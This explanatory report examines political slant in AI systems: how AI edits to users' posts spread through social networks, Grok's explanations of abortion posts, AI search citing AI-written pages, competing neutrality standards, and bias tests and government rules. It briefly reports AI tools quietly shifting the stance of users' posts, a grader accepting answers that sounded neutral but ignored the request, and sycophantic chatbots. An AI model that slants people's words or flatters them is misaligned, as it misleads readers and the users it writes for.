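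In a two-person example, Ana and Ben read only each other's posts about raising the minimum wage. Ana starts at 0.4 and Ben at 0.6, so their average is 0.5. Both have a stubbornness of 0.2, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards full support (m = 0.9, ν = 1). Ana's post reaches Ben as 0.46, and Ben's reaches Ana as 0.64. Ana's next opinion is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.592, and Ben's is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.488.

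| Round | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.592 | 0.488 | 0.540 |
| 2 | 0.511 | 0.626 | 0.569 |
| Eventually | 0.631 | 0.654 | 0.643 |

Without the AI, the average would have stayed at 0.5. Editing the two original posts once adds an average of 0.05, but the eventual shift is 0.143, nearly three times as much. In the second round, the AI edits posts that already reflect the first round's edits, and each later round adds a smaller amount.

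If everyone is equally stubborn and each person has the same total influence on others, the eventual shift equals the effect of one edit multiplied by:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The network amplifies the edit when this factor is above 1, which requires m(1 − λ) > λ. This happens only if people give more weight to others than to their original opinions and the edits are fairly weak. With a stubbornness of 0.5, the factor in the example falls to 0.91, so the shift is slightly smaller than that of a single edit. A strong edit can have a lower factor than a weak one and still cause a larger total shift.

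The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, with edits estimated from Gemma's output. When 60% of users had all their posts edited, average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the effect of one edit. In the simplified formula, a factor that high requires a very impressionable population, in which people give their original opinion only about a tenth of the weight.

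### Grok's explanations of posts

On X, users can press "Explain this post" to have Grok add context to someone else's post. In the network model, f then represents the opinion this context supports. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions and ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Each explanation contained three claims, 1,170 in all, which GPT-5.4 sorted by stance.

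For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated explanations of the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

The researchers then removed X's four content guidelines one at a time. The imbalance came mainly from the instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". This instruction widened the gap in support by 20 points, and the gap that remained without it was not statistically significant.

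This is strong evidence about the effect of one instruction, but only for abortion and for posts first published in 2016. It also suggests that AI errors don't all point the same way. The models that edited posts generally shifted them in favour of abortion, while Grok's explanations leaned against it. The two effects could partly cancel out across a population that used both, but people who used only one service would receive only its slant.

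### What the network model leaves out

In the model, a change in a text's score counts as a change in what readers believe the writer thinks, and readers respond to it in full. Nobody in the study read the edited posts. A reader may recognise the polished enthusiasm of an AI edit and discount it, or may already know a friend's real view. The experiment therefore shows that edited posts convey a slant, but that readers adopt it is an assumption of the model, which the experiment did not test.

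Exposure to AI is also more regular in the simulations than in real life. The AI edits every post by users who adopt it, and the whole network discusses the same subject for 100 rounds. Many people often see AI summaries, but rarely on the same political question. LinkedIn has since discontinued its post-improvement tool, which was one of the study's main examples.

Other sources weaken the effect considerably. The Reuters Institute found that only 1% of people call AI their main source of news, and most voters in the May survey planned to learn about candidates from news articles and conversations. Suppose Ana and Ben keep the same stubbornness but give 20% of their total weight to a newspaper that stays at 0.5, leaving 60% for each other's posts. The average then settles at 0.565, and the shift is less than half its original size. A newspaper that shared the AI's slant would increase the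 shift instead.

Users in the main model never learn to distrust the AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulate a version in which stubbornness and adoption change over time, but the changes depend on users' opinions and social influence, not on whether users have noticed a slant. Learning to distrust the AI could reduce the effect, but people can only correct for a slant they recognise.

The form of the edit also affects how far opinions move. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), which studies populations of language models, adds a constant shift, b, to the average opinion, here m(t), after every exchange: m(t+1) = m(t) + b. Any positive b eventually drives the average close to 1, wherever it starts. At 0.04 per round, Ana and Ben would go from 0.5 to 1 in 13 rounds. In the Oxford model, their attachment to their original opinions stops the average at 0.643, and the edits shrink as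 opinions approach ν. A constant shift is a poor assumption for people, because their memories and experiences pull them back.

Even the Oxford model assumes that the AI stays the same, but companies replace models and rewrite instructions, sometimes within days. In the table of reversals, Gemma reversed anti-feminist posts about three times as often as GPT-5.6 Luna did, so the choice of model can matter a great deal.

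### How model-written text becomes a source

An edited post or a generated article can outlast the conversation that produced it. Suppose a campaigner asks a chatbot for an article on the minimum wage and publishes the result. An AI search system might then cite the article in an answer, and a developer might later collect the page as training text. If several campaigners use the same chatbot this way, an answer may cite five pages that look like independent sources but all repeat one model's choice of facts.

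*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%), so there is plenty of it to retrieve. The count includes pages that people wrote and a model edited. The share is rising faster each year.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often AI search tools cite AI-generated pages. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the web interfaces ordinary users see. The answers cited 26,266 distinct pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classified 3,056 of these pages, about 16%, as AI-generated.

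| Service | Cited pages classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share is probably higher. Pangram made no errors on 200 human-written texts and 200 newly generated ones, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI content. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited and wrongly flagged none, the overall share would be about 23%. That is close to the estimate for the web as a whole, which would suggest that AI search does little to screen out such pages. The comparison is rough because the two studies sampled different pages.

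AI-generated pages are not necessarily wrong or slanted. Pangram flagged some pages on a US government archive of medical research, where scientists may have used a model to polish their papers. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not measure the pages' political slant or test whether the pages changed the answers that cited them.

### Whether the loop strengthens a slant

The audit covers one step in a longer cycle. Researchers have evidence on several of the other steps, but nobody has traced a slant through all of them.

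| Link | What researchers have measured | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Models slant the text they write | Direction of edits on 13 topics | How much of that text people publish |
| The text fills the web | About a quarter of crawlable pages | Its slant compared with human-written pages |
| AI search cites it | About 16% of the cited pages tested | Its effect on the answers |
| Developers train on it | Its presence on pages they could collect | How much remains after they filter their data |
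| The next model leans further | No direct measurement in these studies | A comparison of models trained with and without it |

A slant does not have to grow as it goes round. Suppose human-written text leans 0.10 to one side and a model simply reproduces the average lean of its training text. Its output also leans 0.10, so mixing that output into the next training collection changes nothing. The lean grows only if something else, such as fine-tuning, adds to it each time:

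next model's lean = (1 − a) × H + a × L + c

If human-written text has a lean of 0.10 and fine-tuning adds another 0.10, a model trained only on human text has a lean of 0.20. If models write a quarter of the training text for every later model, the lean levels off at about 0.23. If they write three-quarters of it, the lean levels off at 0.50.

The leans in this illustration are invented, and the real values could be higher or lower. Developers may filter out much of the model-written text, which lowers a. If readers adopt the slant and it carries into their own writing, H also rises, and a filter for AI writing cannot remove that increase.

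Experiments could separately test how AI-generated text affects the opinions in search answers and in newly trained models. For answers, researchers could run an AI search system twice on the same questions, replacing the AI-generated pages in one run with human-written pages of similar relevance. For training, they could train two models on collections that match in topic, date and length but differ in the share of AI-generated text, then apply the same fine-tuning to both. Repeating the training over several generations of models would show whether the bias grows, levels off or fades.

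## What counts as a neutral answer, and what brings a model closer to it

Anyone who wants to keep a model's slant from spreading has to decide what counts as a neutral answer. There are several standards, and an answer that meets one can fail another.

### Four standards for one question

Suppose a user asks, "Should the country put a tariff on imported steel?" Suppose also that nine in ten studies find that such tariffs eliminate more jobs at firms that buy steel than they save at steel mills, and that 55% of voters favour the tariff. These figures are invented to make the standards easy to compare.

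| Standard | Answer |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment of two sides | "Supporters say the tariff would save jobs at steel mills. Opponents say it would cost jobs at firms that buy steel." |
| Proportion to the evidence | "Nine in ten studies find that such tariffs cost more jobs than they save. One in ten disagrees." |
| Proportion to public opinion | "Most voters favour the tariff because it would save jobs at steel mills. A large minority fear losses at firms that buy steel." |
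| Refusal to take a side | "Whether the tariff is worthwhile depends on your priorities, so I won't recommend for or against it." |

Equal treatment is the easiest standard to check, since a tester can compare the space and care given to each side without deciding who is right. It also protects unpopular views. But the first answer doesn't show that most studies support the opponents' claim about jobs, so a reader could conclude that the research is evenly split.

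An answer that weights each view by the evidence for it corrects that impression. However, counting studies can't settle whether saving a steel town is worth higher prices for everyone else. Somebody also has to judge the evidence, and economists who study the minimum wage disagree even about whether to count job losses or measure their size.

Following public opinion makes some sense for a question about values, but here it favours the side with the weaker claim about jobs. Public opinion also changes. According to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on political tests of chatbots, before Donald Trump's rise most Republicans cited the evidence against tariffs. A model that kept giving the same sceptical answer would have come to look left-leaning.

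The political centre also differs between countries. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a comparison of six models' texts on Swedish election issues with the positions of Swedish parties. Most models usually landed near the middle, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. The same texts might look left-leaning to an American reader.

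The fourth answer leaves the decision to the user by refusing to take a side, but it also withholds a well-supported finding about jobs. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), the political economist Andrew Hall discusses how a neutral stance could also reinforce the status quo. If the country has no steel tariff, refusing to take a side favours those who want to keep it that way.

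Combining these standards works better than using any one alone. The answer could report the evidence on jobs in proportion, treat the competing values equally, and leave the recommendation to the user. Public opinion could help decide which value disputes deserve two sides. This is hardest when people disagree about whether a dispute is factual, or whether the evidence is strong enough to settle it.

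### How developers grade their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. For example, the neutral prompt on the border asks about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative prompt describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't stopping it.

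OpenAI's test counts five kinds of behaviour as bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing to engage for no valid reason. The GPT-5 thinking model grades each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

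These scores measure how closely a model follows OpenAI's standard. The company wrote the reference answers used to develop the grading rules, and even those did not score zero. Without knowing what they scored, it is hard to tell how much of a model's score of 0.1 reflects bias and how much a strict grader. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 2% were political, up to one in 200 political responses could show signs of bias.

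Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) tests whether models answer requests for opposite political positions with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. For example, one request is for an essay supporting a Democratic healthcare policy, and its pair is for an essay supporting a Republican one. The test has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

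| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The last column matters because Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed. GPT-5 had no such instructions, which may partly explain its lower score, although Gemini did best without any.

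The test scored two other behaviours separately. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, compared with 9% for Llama 4 and almost none for Grok 4.

Having Claude grade Claude could bias the results, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed in 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

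High agreement shows that the graders are consistent, but they could all be making the same errors. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Such errors matter most when a model has to place a text on a left–right scale. They affect paired requests less, because the grader mainly compares the quality of two responses.

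The paired test is close to the equal-treatment standard and has the same weakness. A model could lose points for offering less evidence for the steel tariff, even if it did so because less exists. Many of the tasks also ask the model to argue one side. Doing this equally well for both sides does not show which facts the model would choose for someone who asked an open question.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, repeats the test. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. A Claude model again did the grading. With scores this close to the maximum, the test can no longer measure much difference between new models.

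### How the test conditions change the verdict

Outside testers have reached much harsher conclusions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a 2026 Washington Post investigation in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%.

The Post had limited answers to 30 words and asked for ninth-grade language. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test on two models, first removing the word limit, then the remaining instructions. A final version also excluded "fringe" questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. It kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

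| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The essay treats the word limit as unrealistic, which is fair for a chatbot conversation. The limit is more realistic for synthesised answers in search, because the typical Google summary in Pew Research Center's data had only 67 words. The worrying result in the first row may therefore apply more to short summaries than the reassuring result in the last row.

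An answer can also mention both sides and still favour one. When the answers in the last row were scored more strictly, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's and 29.5% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side. But some of the questions were loaded. One set government control of college classes against "academic freedom", so a defence of academic freedom could count as a left-leaning preference.

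### Whether these tests cover answers built from sources

OpenAI excluded web search from its evaluation because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. Anthropic's test grades one response to one short prompt. Both evaluations can show what a model tends to emphasise and how willing it is to engage. These tendencies probably affect its summaries too, but neither evaluation tests what happens when the retrieved documents lean one way.

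A model with no slant of its own would do well on a test of direct answers, but its answers could still be slanted when it draws on documents. If it passed on 60% of its documents' slant, and those documents scored −0.43 like the ones Kim and colleagues' original retriever found, its answers would score about −0.26 under the formula for a system's slant.

In a study of Japanese party recommendations, Miyazaki and Hall gave five models invented voter profiles and collected 36,300 responses. When a profile contained left-leaning policy views, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held identical positions on those issues. The researchers trace this slant to the available information. Asking the models for their own opinions on the same policies might not have revealed it.

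Personalisation creates a similar gap. In the audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, switching on ChatGPT's memory changed an answer's slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than repeating the question with memory off did. A test that sends every prompt from a blank account cannot detect this effect.

Some outside audits grade the sources. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. Because the 90% combines three kinds of failure, it is a poor measure of how often the sources were the problem.

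A better test would give a model a fixed set of documents, ask it paired questions about them, and then repeat the questions with the documents' slant reversed. The first run would show whether the model treats both users alike, and the second would show how much of the documents' slant it passes on.

### How users rate the slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public, rather than a model, to judge models' answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them.

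On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans perceived a stronger slant, according to Harrison. Raters saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's. xAI's models came second, despite the company's promise of unbiased output. Raters could not reliably distinguish Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral ones.

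Because the parties agreed, it is less likely that Republicans were simply objecting to answers they disliked. One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model's answer was that it should be abolished because execution allows no second chance. The answer left out victims' families and deterrence.

The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty included strong arguments from both sides and a statement that the states remain divided. Users saw less slant in such answers and rated them as better. The drop in perceived left-leaning slant was largest among Republicans.

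These results show that a short instruction can make answers seem fairer. It is less clear whether the instruction improves the choice of facts, because the neutral answers also used more words like "balance", "complex" and "careful", which might reassure readers by themselves. People can also mistake agreement for neutrality, as they did with sycophantic chatbots. Hall acknowledges that users may see a wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. Their perceptions are therefore most useful for value disputes like the death penalty, which research could not settle.

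### What the US government requires

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

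The two principles can conflict, as with the steel tariff. Truth-seeking is a reason to tell the user that most studies find a net loss of jobs, but an official who supports the tariff might call that answer partisan.

The order's wording also does not cover a slant that a model absorbed from its pretraining text, because that is not an intentional judgement by the developer. It might allow a deliberate slant if the company published the instruction that caused it.

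*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) followed in December with detailed guidance. Agencies must put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, add them to existing ones. Every vendor must supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary document such as a system card, resources for users and a way to report biased output. For some uses, agencies may ask for more, including system prompts, the results of tests with paired political prompts, and features that show an answer's sources.

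The guidance sets no passing score and advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights. It tells agencies to make the requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions to contracting staff in May. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the requirements to them anyway. The memorandum expires after two years unless the government extends it.

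Such rules may introduce their own slant. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects that the administration demanded unbiased AI without explaining what counts as bias, how to test for it, or what would keep the policy from becoming censorship. A vendor that doesn't know what counts as bias has a reason to avoid answers that might annoy the officials who pay it. The order's title names only one side's ideology, which could make vendors worry more about seeming left-leaning than right-leaning. Even neutral-sounding instructions can have a political effect, as X's request for "truthful" insights did in Grok's explanations of abortion posts.

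A government does have a legitimate interest in buying tools that people of all parties can trust. The December guidance mostly asks for documents and test results, which gives officials less power over individual answers than a list of approved positions would. It applies only to federal purchases, but it could still affect other users, because a company may prefer to maintain one model for all its customers. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic published its even-handedness test amid the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

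Researchers could test whether the rules have shifted answers by giving the same prompts, with no system instructions, to versions of a model from before and after the order. The most useful questions would be those on which the administration has a strong position. A change towards that position would be some evidence that the rules had an effect, although companies alter many other things between versions.

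### Whether training for even-handedness carries over

Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude during training for responses that fit a set of written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. Anthropic hopes a general trait will also carry over to requests that the training did not include.

Whether it does is uncertain. In its 2025 post, Anthropic calls the process experimental and gives no figure for how far the traits carry over to new tasks.

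The September system card offers a little evidence, reporting that Mythos 5.1 improved on its predecessor mainly in humorous stories that argue a political position and in attempts to convince the user of one. The earlier model was evidently less even-handed in these tasks, despite the general training. Since Anthropic uses the same published test for successive models, the higher score could mean that even-handedness now extends further, or that training has come to fit these kinds of request.

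Models rank differently again in longer conversations. The company Vetto tested whether models stay neutral while a simulated user keeps pressing them to agree. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time on a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Gemini had been the most balanced model in the Post's short-answer test. Vetto used only 54 scenarios, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Grok and Gemini is too large to dismiss. Presenting both sides once and resisting a persistent user appear to be separate skills.

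Training on balanced examples doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Graham and colleagues used such examples as a control, and they still shifted GPT-4.1 to the right. When Lai and colleagues tried neutrality prompts and preference training on summaries of retrieved sources, these methods mostly made the answers less complete without removing the biased facts. Developers should therefore measure the fairness of summaries directly rather than infer it from a good score on essays.

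### Disclosure, visible sources and attribution

If no training method guarantees neutrality, companies can at least make a slant easier to find, for example by disclosing their training data. Ceron and colleagues could compare models' stances with the text the models were trained on only because the developers had published it. By contrast, the September system card describes Claude's data as a proprietary mix of public web text, other datasets and text generated by models. It mentions filtering and the removal of duplicates, but a researcher could not estimate the data's political lean from this description.

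Full publication would help researchers most, though it could expose trade secrets and private information. A breakdown by language, publisher and date would pose less risk to companies and still allow some checks. A person reading about the steel tariff couldn't learn from either why the answer left out a particular study.

An answer comes closer to neutral when it shows how the system selected its sources. A list of citations does only part of this, because it omits the pages the system found and rejected, and it may include little about who runs the cited sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on an audit of 168 election answers from seven chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In 48.2% of the answers, the chatbot cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

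Labels showing who owns and funds each site would address this if users can check how the labeller decides. NewsGuard sells such labels, so it has a commercial interest in the problem it found. Even good labels do little if they appear only after a click, because users clicked a link inside Google's summaries in 1% of visits. A complete record of retrieved and rejected pages would be more useful to auditors, who could use it to detect a slant across thousands of answers.

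Attribution puts some of the same information where people will read it. An answer might read: "The steelworkers' union says the tariff would save jobs at mills. Nine in ten studies find that such tariffs eliminate more jobs than they save, and carmakers oppose it for that reason." Readers can see who has an interest in the outcome and which claim rests on research. Attribution also addresses one of the most common faults OpenAI found in its models, which is presenting political opinions as their own.

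This is probably the most useful of the three options for ordinary readers, because it requires no extra clicks or technical knowledge. It may not reduce the influence of a slanted answer by much, because warnings about bias worked only partly or not at all. It also doesn't determine who gets quoted. The tariff example takes about 30 words, nearly half of a typical search summary, and still leaves out the voters, the steel towns and the government's reasons for proposing the tariff.
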